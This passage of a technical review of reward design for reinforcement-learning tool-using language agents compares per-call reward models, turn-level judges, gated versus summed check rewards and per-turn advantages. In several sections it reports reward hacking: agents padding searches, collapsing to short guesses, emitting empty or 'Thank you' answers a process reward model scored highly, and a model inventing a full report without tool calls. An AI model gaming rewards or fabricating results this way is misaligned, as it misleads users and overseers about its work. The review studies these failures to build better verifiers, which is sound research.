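- a program to multiply 8 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.125 (unnecessary),
- a long program that printed the right area for a triangle but contained a lot of unused code (low quality).

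As the last example shows, the judge gives a quality label of 0 even for a minor flaw that probably wouldn't stop the call from working.

The Tool-call Reward Model (TRM) was trained on 10,000 runs in which DeepSeek-R1 answered questions with a search engine. After reading each whole run, DeepSeek-R1 labelled every call 0 or 1 for necessity and 0 or 1 for quality, and the product of the two labels was the training target. TRM is a smaller language model with its output layer replaced by a classifier. It reads the run up to the end of a tool response and predicts the probability that the product for that call is 1. In a sample of 100 runs, human annotators found 89% of the necessity labels and 89% of the quality labels correct. If errors in the two labels are independent, both are right for only about 79% of calls, although the product can be right even when one label is wrong.

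The comparison of model sizes measured how often TRM picked a correct answer from up to five generated for each question. The table averages the results for one to five candidates. TRM was trained partly on questions from HotpotQA, but not on any from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Method of choosing | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| TRM, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.0% | 12.6% |
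| TRM, 1.5 billion | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| TRM, 3 billion | 29.9% | 15.3% |
| TRM, 7 billion | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Perfect choice | 32.6% | 16.7% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models work best with this much data and suggest that the largest one overfitted. However, the 1.3-point gap between the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models could be noise, because doubling the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 runs lowered the 3-billion-parameter TRM's HotpotQA score by 1.4 points, from 28.8% to 27.4%. These scores also suggest that most of the benefit came from the first 1,000 runs. TRM's ranking includes its own prediction of whether the final answer is correct, so these results don't test the call scores alone.

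The ablations, which remove parts of the method, used TRM in training. They measured the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter search agent on seven question-answering datasets:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 32.8% |
| With TRM, quality label only | 31.1% |
| With TRM, necessity label only | 32.3% |
| With TRM, both labels | 34.9% |
| TRM's call scores combined into one score per run | 33.6% |
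| A learned model that scores the whole run | 29.9% |

Training with either label alone was worse than training with no TRM. With only the quality label, the agent made 3.96 calls per question, compared with 2.75 with both labels. A well-worded search gets a 1 for quality even if the agent already has the information, so the agent can get more reward by searching again. The necessity label alone kept calls down to 2.82 per question but didn't reward wording them well.

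The learned whole-run score performed worst of the six, and Ma and colleagues think scoring entire runs added noise. Combining the call scores into one number recovered some of the gain, and giving each turn its own score recovered more. In GRPO, they compare each turn's score only with scores for the same turn in other attempts, because pooling all the turns taught the agent to make fewer calls.

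Other verifiers define usefulness more narrowly. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a call is necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without that tool. The judge sees the question, the type of tool and the input, but not the response. Unnecessary calls lower the reward and necessary ones don't change it, so making extra calls can't increase the reward.

Researchers disagree on whether the judge should consider a tool's response when assessing a call. Suppose the agent searches for hotels beside the conference center and finds that all of them are full. The search contributed nothing to the itinerary, but it was a sensible thing to try. *ToolTurns* (2026) instructs its judge that a useless response doesn't make a call unnecessary if the call could have produced something useful. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) uses one judgment for whether the call targeted evidence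 that the task needs and another for whether the agent's next reasoning step picked up the information. An agent that makes the right search and then overlooks the answer gets credit only for the search. This method needs a list of the required evidence in advance, so it's easier to apply to a question with a known answer than to planning a trip.

### TARL: a judge that scores each turn

Some mistakes are clear only from what happens later. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GPT-4.1 to score every turn after the conversation ends, giving it the correct tool calls for reference. The method, Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL), trains an agent to handle simulated customers' requests to a shop, such as exchanging an item or cancelling an order.

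The judge gives each turn one of three scores:

- 1 if the agent did everything correctly,
- 0 for a minor problem that it later fixed, or for a turn that went wrong only because of an earlier major mistake,
- −1 for a major mistake, such as cancelling the wrong order.

A run can have only one −1. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a Bluetooth speaker and the agent picks the wrong variant. Everything it does afterwards to complete the exchange is wrong too, but only the turn with the wrong choice gets −1. Without this rule, the total penalty would depend on how long the conversation continued after the mistake.

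A rule-based check of the final changes to the shop's database adds 10 points for success. Good turns add at most 5 points in total, however long the run, and a major mistake subtracts 5. A perfect run gets 15, and a run that fails because of one major mistake gets between −5 and 0. With GRPO, Tan and colleagues add all these points into one score for the run, so the judge's scores distinguish better from worse failures but don't direct the update to particular turns.

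An 8-billion-parameter model completed 42.6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, before training. Training with ordinary GRPO raised this to 51.3%, and training with TARL raised it to 53.9%. Adding maths problems to TARL training, to keep the agent reasoning at length, raised it to 57.4%, but adding them without TARL made little difference. The share of tasks completed on all four attempts rose from 27.0% with GRPO to 30.4% with TARL and 33.9% with TARL plus maths problems.

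The headline improvement of 6.1 points thus comes from the combination, and TARL alone accounts for 2.6. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 115 tasks, so 2.6 points would be three tasks. The consistent gains on repeated attempts make the effect more believable, but it's small. With PPO, giving each turn its own score made training unstable. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because it relies too heavily on the judge being accurate. The judge also needs the correct tool calls, as Qu and colleagues' matching does, so TARL in this form wouldn't work for an open-ended itinerary.

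### Whether the answer agrees with the tool responses

Agreement is easier to check on open-ended tasks because the tool responses supply the reference. In Ning and colleagues' verifier, the judge checks for each turn whether the final itinerary accurately reflects the tool response, and every turn has to pass.

In the Wuhan run, the judge compares the itinerary with the list of trains and then with the list of hotels. The first comparison should expose an invented 07:30 train in place of the G3124, and the second should expose a real hotel given the wrong distance from the river.

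Two design problems remain. The analysis below is this report's own, and the rubrics from Ning and colleagues may already address parts of these problems.

The judge may wrongly penalise the agent for results it was right to discard. Suppose the agent also searches for flights, finds none that arrive in time and books the train. The itinerary doesn't mention flights, so a judge that takes "accurately reflects" literally could fail the flight search and reduce the whole reward to 0. The risk increases with every option the agent explores. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of discarded results, an itinerary with four of them has a 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% chance of rejection for this reason alone. Training would then favour agents that explore fewer options.

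The judge should therefore fail a turn only if the itinerary contradicts the tool response, and an omission should count as a contradiction only if it matters to the traveller. Even then, two responses can contradict each other. A hotel may have a room in one search and be full in a later one, and no itinerary that includes the hotel can agree with both. Ning and colleagues reduce this problem in training by storing tool responses and refreshing them every 24 hours, so repeated searches usually return the same results. In live use, the judge would need a rule such as using the latest response.

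The other problem is that a loop over tool responses can miss a claim that none of them mentions. If the itinerary promises a free breakfast and no tool returned anything about breakfast, the train and hotel turns both pass. An agent that never searched for trains could invent one, and there would be no train list to contradict it. If a run has no tool calls, the loop has nothing to check, and the run passes because the product of zero verdicts is 1. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls but returned a complete report, including 1,200 bottles of water that didn't match the environment's records and a submission ID that didn't exist.

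### Starting from claims instead

The alternative is to split the answer into claims and look for evidence for each one. *AgentLTL* (2026) does this by requiring every entity in the final answer to appear in an earlier tool response. The invented train fails this check whether or not the agent searched for trains. The discarded flights don't affect the result, because no claim refers to them.

A rule that checks entities can miss errors in how they are paired. If the agent swaps the departure times of its two trains, every train number and time still appears in the train list. To catch the swap, the verifier must check the whole claim that the G3124 leaves at 06:54. Some legitimate claims have no direct source, such as the hour the agent allowed for crossing the city. A strict verifier would reject that estimate, but one lenient enough to accept it might also accept other guesses.

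*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) shows that one sentence can make several claims. "You have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline" implies that the agent called the email tool, that the tool returned three results, and that the emails are about the deadline. A log can show whether the call happened and a program can count the results, but deciding whether the emails are about the deadline takes judgment.

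A verifier that starts from claims can also miss evidence against them. Suppose the hotel search lists a hotel 233 metres from the river, and a later web search reports that the hotel is closed for repairs. A verifier that stops at the first supporting passage would accept the claim about the distance and miss the closure notice, which a loop over the tool responses would reach. The table gives the verdicts expected from each direction if the judge follows its instructions literally and makes no mistakes.

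| Case | Start from each tool response | Start from each claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rightly discards a flight search | May reject | Accepts |
| It invents a train after searching for trains | Rejects | Rejects |
| It invents a train without searching | Accepts | Rejects |
| It swaps two real departure times | Rejects | Accepts if it checks only entities |
| It ignores a notice that the hotel is closed | Rejects | May accept |

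Neither column is right in every row, so a careful verifier would look for support for each claim and then search the responses for contradictions.

Several methods for search agents start from the claims that a question requires. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks the question into small factual statements in advance, then checks whether the agent identified the people or things involved, whether the cited web pages support each statement, and whether the supported statements connect to the answer. *EG-GRPO* (2026) uses a judge to find the earliest tool response that supports each required claim and credits that turn, so finding the same fact again gets no further credit. Both would reward an agent for gathering the right evidence, but an invented detail that the question didn't ask for could go undetected.

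Checks on individual turns catch lucky guesses. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains agents to query a database of linked facts, adds a reward that counts only facts the agent retrieved, so a fact recalled from memory earns nothing. An agent that happened to remember a real train number would have to look it up to get this reward.

Checking whether text is faithful to the evidence seems to be harder for a model judge than assessing general quality. *ParaAgent* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 100 runs and found agreement on 89% of quality verdicts and 83% of faithfulness verdicts. A smaller judge matched the larger one on quality but agreed with the human labels on only 76% of faithfulness verdicts.

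## Combining feasibility and consistency checks in one reward

*DeepTravel* (Ning et al.) combines the verdicts of a feasibility check and a consistency check into a single reward, because either check alone can pass a bad itinerary. The feasibility check can miss an invented train, and the consistency check can pass an itinerary that copies the timetable correctly but gets the traveller there too late.

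### The two-stage gate

In the first stage, DeepSeek-R1 judges feasibility. Its prompt contains the user's request and the final itinerary, but no tool responses. The human-written rubric has six questions: whether the answer is complete, whether the agent understood the main requirement, whether the logic is sound, whether the plan meets specific requirements, whether it meets other constraints, and whether it includes a backup plan. The judge explains its reasoning and then picks one of six conclusions, ranging from "very satisfied" to "dissatisfied".

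One of the options is "basically satisfied", for itineraries that miss a constraint or a specific requirement. The paper doesn't specify whether this counts as a pass. If it does, an itinerary with a hotel far from the river could still get the full reward.

An infeasible itinerary gets a reward of 0 and the evaluation stops. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1 judges each turn separately, with that turn's tool response added to the prompt. It checks whether the agent made a sensible call with the right parameters, and whether the itinerary accurately reflects what the tool returned. The first check goes beyond consistency and should catch a hotel search for the wrong night, even if the agent copied the results correctly.

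Both prompts also list the agent's six tools. If the judge can call them, it could look up the travel time across Wuhan instead of relying on the agent's estimate, but the paper doesn't report how often it does so.

Let $F$ be the feasibility verdict and $C_i$ the verdict on turn $i$, each either 0 or 1. For a run with $T$ tool-using turns, the reward is

$$r = F \cdot \prod_{i=1}^{T} C_i$$

The table shows three versions of the Wuhan trip. The second uses a real train that arrives at 15:40, after the deadline. The third has the right train, the G3124, but the wrong departure time, 07:30 instead of 06:54.

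| Itinerary | Feasible ($F$) | Agrees with train list ($C_1$) | Agrees with hotel list ($C_2$) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives too late | 0 | not checked | not checked | 0 |
| Invented departure time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The reward multiplies the two checks, so their order doesn't affect it. Checking feasibility first only avoids judge calls on itineraries that would get 0 anyway. GRPO also treats the late arrival and the invented departure time as equally bad, although the itinerary with the invented time needs only one correction.

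### Training the travel agent

Ning and colleagues trained two agents from the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Before reinforcement learning, they had DeepSeek-R1 plan trips with the same tools and kept about 1,000 trajectories that passed the reward system. They then trained both models to imitate these trajectories, a stage they call the *cold start*. DeepSeek-R1 also judged these trajectories and provided the rewards during reinforcement learning.

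Reinforcement learning used about 500 requests, 50 of them for validation. Most were difficult, and people had checked them and removed any that made no sense. The agent made eight attempts at each request, of at most eight turns each. A hundred training steps took about 30 hours on 8 H800 GPUs for the smaller agent and 32 for the larger one.

With an all-or-nothing reward, one bad turn gives the whole trajectory a 0, so on hard requests there are many groups in which every trajectory scores 0. The filter for near-equal rewards discards these groups. Replaying the failed requests made little difference early in training but helped later, once the agent could solve some of them.

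Ning and colleagues tested on 6,224 real requests from DiDi's app and 1,000 synthetic ones, half of which included personal constraints such as a budget. The same reward system scored all the results. Human annotators also rated a random sample of 50 itineraries drawn from both sets of requests.

| Agent | Real requests, passed by the reward system | Sample, passed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26.72% | 26% |
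| Qwen3-8B after cold start | 40.00% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 49.75% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 32.94% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B after cold start | 50.03% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B after reinforcement learning | 62.77% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.89% | 72% |

The larger agent outperformed DeepSeek-R1, the model that had supplied its demonstrations and rewards. This is possible because checking an itinerary against a rubric and a list of trains is probably easier than planning one. By the human ratings, though, most of the improvement came from the cold start, which accounts for 32 of the 44 points the smaller agent gained and 28 of the 44 the larger agent gained.

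Reinforcement learning seems to have helped most with invented facts. In a separate rating of 50 real cases, up to half of the itineraries contained factual errors before this training, and fewer than 20% did afterwards.

### What each check contributed

To separate the effects of the two checks, Ning and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter agent without one or the other. The first three columns of results cover synthetic requests, and the last gives the human ratings.

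| Checks used in training | Medium, no constraints | Hard, no constraints | Hard, with constraints | Real requests | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36.84% | 20.24% | 21.40% | 49.75% | 70% |
| Turn checks only | 35.47% | 18.24% | 20.75% | 26.52% | 66% |
| Feasibility check only | 28.04% | 5.25% | 10.76% | 32.45% | 58% |

They conclude that the turn checks contribute more, perhaps because complicated trips need checking turn by turn. The results on synthetic requests and the human ratings support this, but on real requests, removing the feasibility check hurt performance more than removing the turn checks.

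Both single-check agents also scored below the 40.00% that the model had reached on real requests before reinforcement learning. Taken at face value, these scores mean that reinforcement learning with only one check made the model worse at real requests. In the human ratings, however, neither agent fell below the cold-start model's 58%. One of the two real-request scores, 32.45%, may also be a copying error, because an agent trained with both checks but no cold start has exactly the same score.

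The human ratings are too few to be conclusive. In a sample of 50, the three percentages correspond to 35, 33 and 29 acceptable itineraries. If the samples are independent, the 12-point difference between the first and last has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The 15-point gap on hard requests without constraints is less likely to be, because there were 200 such requests. The 2-point gap in the same column is about four requests.

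Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. With replay removed, the agent passed 8.81% of hard requests without constraints, while ordinary GRPO, which also has no replay, passed 13.52% from the same cold start. The two set-ups should be similar, so a difference of a few points between two rows of the ablation may not mean much.

Another problem is that the same reward system defines both the training target and the test. An agent trained without turn checks is still graded on them, so leaving them out of training is likely to affect its score, and the 5.25% partly reflects this mismatch. A fairer comparison would use a verifier that had no part in training, or many more human ratings.

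The trained agents scored higher with human annotators than with the judge. The judge may have rejected some good itineraries, but the annotators may also have missed errors, and they rated itineraries for a different mix of requests.

Ning and colleagues also say that the gate saves computation, but they don't measure how much. The saving depends on how many itineraries fail the first check and how many turns the others have.

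### Weighted sums

Many training systems add the verdicts up instead:

$$r = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the verdict of check $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. *AgentLTL* gives a weight of 0.5 to following the required procedure, 0.25 to a correct answer and 0.25 to similarity with a reference run. If each term has a maximum of 1, an agent that follows the procedure and the reference perfectly but gives a wrong answer can still get 0.75.

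If the three checks on the Wuhan trip are summed with equal weights, both faulty itineraries get 2/3, provided the late one passes its turn checks. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a sum can't distinguish between combinations of verdicts with the same total. A product has the same problem, but only among failures. The sum also requires running every check on every itinerary, which rules out any saving from stopping early.

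A sum lets the agent learn from groups with no sound itinerary. Suppose five of eight attempts have one fault and the other three have two. The gate gives all eight a 0, so the agent learns nothing from them. The sum gives the five a reward of 2/3 and the three a reward of 1/3, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29. The agent learns to avoid the worse attempts, but training also makes the better ones more likely, including their invented departure times.

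Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, argue that the partial credit is worth having. Their total reward for a run is

$$R = wE + (1-w)P$$

where $E$ scores the final answer and $P$ adds up checks on intermediate work, such as whether the evidence the agent cites appears in the source. They train on $E$ alone for the first 50 updates, and then draw a new $w$ between 0 and 1 at random for each group. On HotpotQA, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 60.18% accuracy, compared with 57.73% for ordinary GRPO.

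The same paper defines a stricter standard, under which a run passes only if at least one check applies and every applicable check succeeds. Xu and colleagues use this standard to describe consistency, not as a reward. Adding the "at least one" condition to the travel gate would still be useful, because it would stop a run with no tool calls from passing the turn checks automatically.

### Why sums invite exploitation

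The usual objection to adding check scores together is that the agent can make up for failing a hard check by passing easy ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from training language models, describes a reward that added points for correctness, grounding claims in tool responses, keeping costs down, avoiding redundant calls and making valid ones. The last four were often easier to earn than correctness, because an agent could more easily appear to behave well than get the right answer.

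In the travel example, the problem would get worse as runs got longer. With equal weights and eight tool-using turns, feasibility would count for only one ninth of the reward, so an agent could get 0.89 for an itinerary that copies every tool response accurately but misses the meeting.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this objection in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, using a simplified model of GRPO training. They consider two rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and any rule for combining them that treats the two alike and gives credit for earning just one. Suppose no answer can earn both. If trying to be correct succeeds 60% of the time and a short guess always earns the brevity reward, the average rewards are 0.6 and 1. Training therefore ends with short guesses, even if the agent mostly tried to be correct at first.

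Giving brevity a lower weight delayed this collapse in their experiments but didn't prevent it. Their remedy is to count the secondary reward only when the agent has earned the primary one:

$$r = v_P + \lambda\, v_P v_A$$

where $v_P$ is the primary verdict, $v_A$ the secondary one and $\lambda$ a positive weight. With this rule, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% for a plain sum. Its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

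The proof doesn't cover the travel gate, because the gate gives no reward for passing only one kind of check. Li and colleagues' rule is a compromise between the gate and a sum. If feasibility were the primary verdict, the rule would give some reward to a feasible itinerary with an invented train. That would help the agent learn from groups in which no itinerary passes both checks, but a traveller couldn't use such an itinerary. The compromise makes more sense when the secondary goal is optional, as brevity is.

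The order of the checks also matters. *VeriGate* (2026) ties its step-level scores to a verifier of the final answer because a good answer checker is reliable, whereas a learned model's scores for individual steps can be biased and exploitable. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to the travel agent, because DeepSeek-R1 performs both checks and the feasibility check has no reference answer. The first stage therefore isn't clearly more reliable than the second.

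*SAIL-RL* (2025) directly compares multiplying verdicts with averaging them. It trains models that work with images and text to decide when to reason at length, using three verdicts: whether the model was right to reason or answer directly, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether its answer was correct. Multiplying the verdicts gave 49.4% on the Math Vision benchmark, compared with 46.1% for averaging, and raised the other two reported scores by 3.1 and 2.3 points. Within the verdict on reasoning, however, an equal-weight average of scores for logic, hallucination and consistency worked best. Multiplying may therefore suit requirements that are all essential, while averaging may suit several aspects of one quality. The tasks didn't involve tools, so the size of the gain may not carry over to agents.

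### Products and minimums

Another option is to take the lowest score, $r = \min_i v_i$. If every verdict is 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, so the two rules would train the travel agent identically. They differ when a judge gives graded scores. For example, three scores of 0.8 have a product of 0.51 and nine have a product of 0.13, but the minimum is 0.8 in both cases. A product of graded scores therefore penalises long runs even when the quality of each turn is the same. The minimum has a different drawback, since it ignores every score except the lowest.

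Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue for using the minimum score when training models on mathematics. They use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Their method, PURE, gives the solution's lowest score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and gives 0 to the steps after it.

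Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.4:

| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum gives the first step a credit of 1.3 even though the third step is a serious mistake, and the agent could raise this credit by adding more easy steps at the start. Adding easy steps doesn't change the minimum, which also keeps the credit for every step within the range of the scores.

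In one example from training, the easy steps were general remarks about how to approach the problem. The sum made these remarks more likely and the attempted solution less likely, so the model was learning to talk about problems without solving them. Training with sums collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

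Taking the minimum over the steps only delayed the exploitation, though. At about training step 270, the process scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to produce empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The process reward model scored these highly because its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues' best model keeps the minimum but adds a separate reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which made training stable.

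This research concerns how to credit the steps of a mathematical solution, not how to combine feasibility and consistency checks. But the argument about padding also applies to the travel gate, since an extra search can't raise the reward. The reward instead encourages too few tool calls. Ning and colleagues track the number of turns during training and treat unusually short runs as a possible sign of reward hacking.

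### When the two levels disagree

The gate counts a run as a failure if it passes only one of the two levels. In *Training Verifier to Assessing Complex Real-World Tool-Use Trajectories*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) discard such runs instead. They trained Tool-Verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model, to judge conversations between a simulated customer and an agent, and used two checks to label its training data.

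The outcome check runs the agent's tool calls on one copy of a shop's database and the correct calls on another, then compares *hashes* of the results, short codes that match if the databases are identical. For the process check, a committee of language models reads the conversation and judges whether the customer behaved coherently, the agent acted sensibly and each tool call was appropriate. A run becomes a positive example if it passes both checks and a negative example if it fails both.

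Leaving out the mixed cases should make the labels cleaner, since a label would be wrong only if both checks were wrong. But some of the most useful examples are mixed, such as an agent that makes the right change to an order without asking the customer to confirm it. Tool-Verifier rejected one run for this fault, while the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B accepted it. Tool-Verifier must have learned the rule from runs that had this fault along with others, or from the general knowledge of its base model.

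On 165 human-labelled runs, Tool-Verifier had a precision of 68.2% and a recall of 71.6%. GPT-4o accepted more of the good runs (81.9%) but had a precision of only 56.8%. Removing the outcome check from the training data lowered Tool-Verifier's precision to 36.3%, and removing the process check lowered it to 28.0%. These drops may be misleading because the two ablations don't seem to use the same labels as the full test set. The test set has 60 good runs, but the published counts for the ablations imply 42 and 49. Both ablated versions were also less accurate than a verifier that rejected every run, which would be right 63.6% of the time.

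The evidence from filtering training data is more convincing. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter agent on synthetic conversations and tested it on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Keeping only the conversations that Tool-Verifier accepted raised the agent's score on retail tasks from 16.6 to 34.2. On airline tasks, which Tool-Verifier hadn't been trained on, the score rose from 13.5 to 39.3, although the filter removed almost two thirds of the data. Sun and colleagues didn't use Tool-Verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent could have adapted to the verifier's mistakes.

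Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a third approach, which sorts runs into four categories. UI-Venus-2 is an agent that operates phones, websites and desktop software. Its trace-level verifier breaks a task into key points, such as opening the right group chat, entering the text and confirming that the post went out. A model looks for evidence of each point in the screenshots and labels the run *completed*, *partial*, *infeasible* or *failed*. A run that enters the text but runs out of steps before posting is partial.

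A second verifier labels each action *correct*, *exploratory*, *ineffective* or *incorrect*. It is given only the information available before the action, so the result can't influence the label. The exploratory label is for reasonable attempts by an agent that states its uncertainty. A similar label could be used for the travel agent's discarded flight search, which a strict consistency check might reject.

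When Ant Group combines the step labels into a verdict on the run, feasibility again comes first, but here it means whether the task was possible at all, rather than whether the result would work. If the task was impossible, Ant Group labels the run infeasible if the agent reported this and failed if the agent didn't notice. If the task was possible but the agent didn't finish it, the run counts as partial only if at least one valid action was specific to the task, so opening the app and scrolling isn't enough.

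The trace-level labels mainly sort data. Completed runs become candidates for training, partial ones go to a queue for repair, and infeasible ones help improve the rules for creating tasks. Ant Group doesn't report an experiment that removes either verifier, so the agent's strong benchmark results don't show how much each contributed.

The infeasible label exposes a gap in the travel reward. If a user asks for a train that reaches Wuhan half an hour after leaving Suzhou, the best answer is that no such train exists. A feasibility check that requires an itinerary to meet every constraint would probably give that answer a 0 and an invented train a better chance of reaching the second stage. Ning and colleagues removed ill-posed requests from their training data. This avoids rewarding the wrong behaviour, but it also gives the agent little practice at telling users that a request can't be met.

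## Assigning the reward to individual turns

Ning and colleagues' travel agent gets a single reward for the whole run, and GRPO applies it to every call the agent made. Ma and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. An agent had to name the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie De La Trémoille. It searched for the man's father, a sensible first step, and found the father's name, but then gave that name as its answer. Because the answer is wrong, training makes the agent less likely to repeat the search as well as the mistake. In successful runs, a pointless search gets the same credit as the one that found the answer.

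Giving each turn its own advantage should fix this, but the turn's score alone isn't enough to compute that advantage, because a turn also affects everything that follows. Most methods therefore combine the turn's score with later scores and the final outcome.

### Computing an advantage for each turn

Wei and colleagues call their version MT-GRPO, for multi-turn GRPO. For a run with $K$ turns, counting the final answer as the last one, it works as follows:

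1. It compares the final outcomes of the attempts, as ordinary GRPO does. This gives each attempt an outcome advantage, $A^O$.
2. At each earlier turn $k$, it samples several alternatives from the same point in the run, scores them, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This gives each alternative an advantage for that turn, $A^I_k$.
3. It adds up the advantages from turn $k$ onwards, with a discount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of later ones:

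$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O$$

The final answer gets only $A^O$.

Ma and colleagues don't sample alternatives within a run. They take complete, independent attempts and use the call scores from their reward model, TRM. They normalise the first turn's scores across the attempts, then the second turn's, and so on, and normalise the outcomes separately. The turn values get a small weight $w$, which is 0.01 for GRPO:

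$$A_k = A^O + w \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \gamma^{\,l-k} A^I_l$$

This formula is slightly simplified, because the discount $\gamma$ applies to each token rather than each turn.

Suppose an agent makes two attempts at the Wuhan request. In the first, it searches carefully for trains and hotels but then invents a hotel in its answer, so the outcome reward is 0. In the second, its searches are clumsy but the itinerary is sound, so the reward is 1. The train searches score 0.9 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so they normalize to +1 and −1. The hotel searches score 0.8 and 0.6, which also normalize to +1 and −1, while the outcome rewards normalize to −1 and +1.

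The table uses a discount of 0.9 and assumes both methods produce these normalised scores. For the first train search, MT-GRPO gives 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, while TRM's version gives −1 + 0.01 × (1 + 0.9) ≈ −0.98.

| Part of the run | Ordinary GRPO | MT-GRPO | TRM's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1: careful train search | −1 | +1.09 | −0.98 |
| Attempt 1: careful hotel search | −1 | +0.10 | −0.99 |
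| Attempt 1: answer with an invented hotel | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Attempt 2: clumsy train search | +1 | −1.09 | +0.98 |
| Attempt 2: clumsy hotel search | +1 | −0.10 | +0.99 |
| Attempt 2: sound answer | +1 | +1 | +1 |

MT-GRPO rewards the careful searches in the failed attempt, while TRM's version still penalises them almost as much as ordinary GRPO does. With such a small weight, the turn scores presumably matter mainly by accumulating over many groups, and in unanimous groups, where the outcome advantage is 0 and nothing else distinguishes the attempts. However, Ma and colleagues found that a larger weight made the agent overemphasise tool use.

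Normalising also hides how large a difference was. Train searches that scored 0.81 and 0.80 would have become +1 and −1 too.

MT-GRPO's comparisons are fairer because all the alternatives start from the same point, but they take a lot of compute. Sampling $G$ alternatives at every turn before the last produces $G^{K-1}$ runs, or about 2.1 million for eight alternatives and eight turns. All the runs also need the same number of turns. TRM's version avoids both restrictions, but it may compare a hotel search in one attempt with a route search in another only because both happened on the second turn.

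### Gains over a single reward

Wei and colleagues tested MT-GRPO on the shortest case, in which a 7-billion-parameter agent searches Wikipedia once and then answers a trivia question. They rewarded the search both for running correctly and for returning results that contained the answer.

| Reward used in training | Points for finding the answer (maximum 0.5) | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
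| Outcome only | 0 | 0% |
| Search and outcome scores merged | 0.37 | 33.5% |
| Separate advantage for each turn | 0.39 | 50.1% |

The agent trained on outcomes alone stopped searching and ended up worse than the untrained model, which scored 4.7%. Because its training failed, the 50-point gap is weak evidence about credit assignment. The merged reward is a better comparison because it uses the same scores as the separate rewards. Agents trained with merged and separate rewards found the answer in their searches about equally often, so most of the 17-point difference must come from the answering turn. Perhaps this is because the merged reward credits the answering turn for a good search even when the answer is bad.

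When the agent could take up to four turns, Wei and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't need the branching runs. They had a model judge score each turn and placed the reward at the end of that turn. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 44.7%, compared with 43.2% for outcome-only training and 42.9% for merged rewards. Training was also more stable. Some of the small accuracy gain may come from formatting. A badly formatted answer can't be marked correct, and the agent formatted 99.9% of its answers correctly, compared with 89.5% after outcome-only training.

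Splitting each run into separate training examples, one per turn, lowered accuracy to 29.3%, even with per-turn rewards. The agents often scored high on their turns but low on their answers, which suggests that a turn's credit needs to include what happened later.

Ma and colleagues compared TRM with outcome-only training on search questions and on math problems that the agent solves by writing Python. Each cell shows average accuracy without TRM, then with it.

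| Task and model size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 3 billion parameters | 32.8% → 34.9% | 42.3% → 43.5% |
| Search, 7 billion | 37.9% → 40.0% | 46.9% → 48.6% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 41.5% → 43.5% | 43.2% → 45.4% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 51.8% → 53.4% | 52.2% → 53.7% |

TRM scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. The consistency makes the effect believable, but it is smaller than the gain of about 9 points in search accuracy from switching from PPO to GRPO. Wei and colleagues found the opposite for similar search agents, with PPO 8 points ahead of GRPO. On these tasks, the choice and implementation of the algorithm seem to matter more than turn-level credit.

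Ma and colleagues got 42.47% accuracy when they normalised the scores for each turn separately and 41.18% when they pooled the scores from all turns. Neither figure matches their main results, so the set-up may have differed. If it was close to the 3-billion-parameter search experiment, pooling did worse than using no turn scores, which gave 42.33% in that experiment.

### When finer credit makes training collapse

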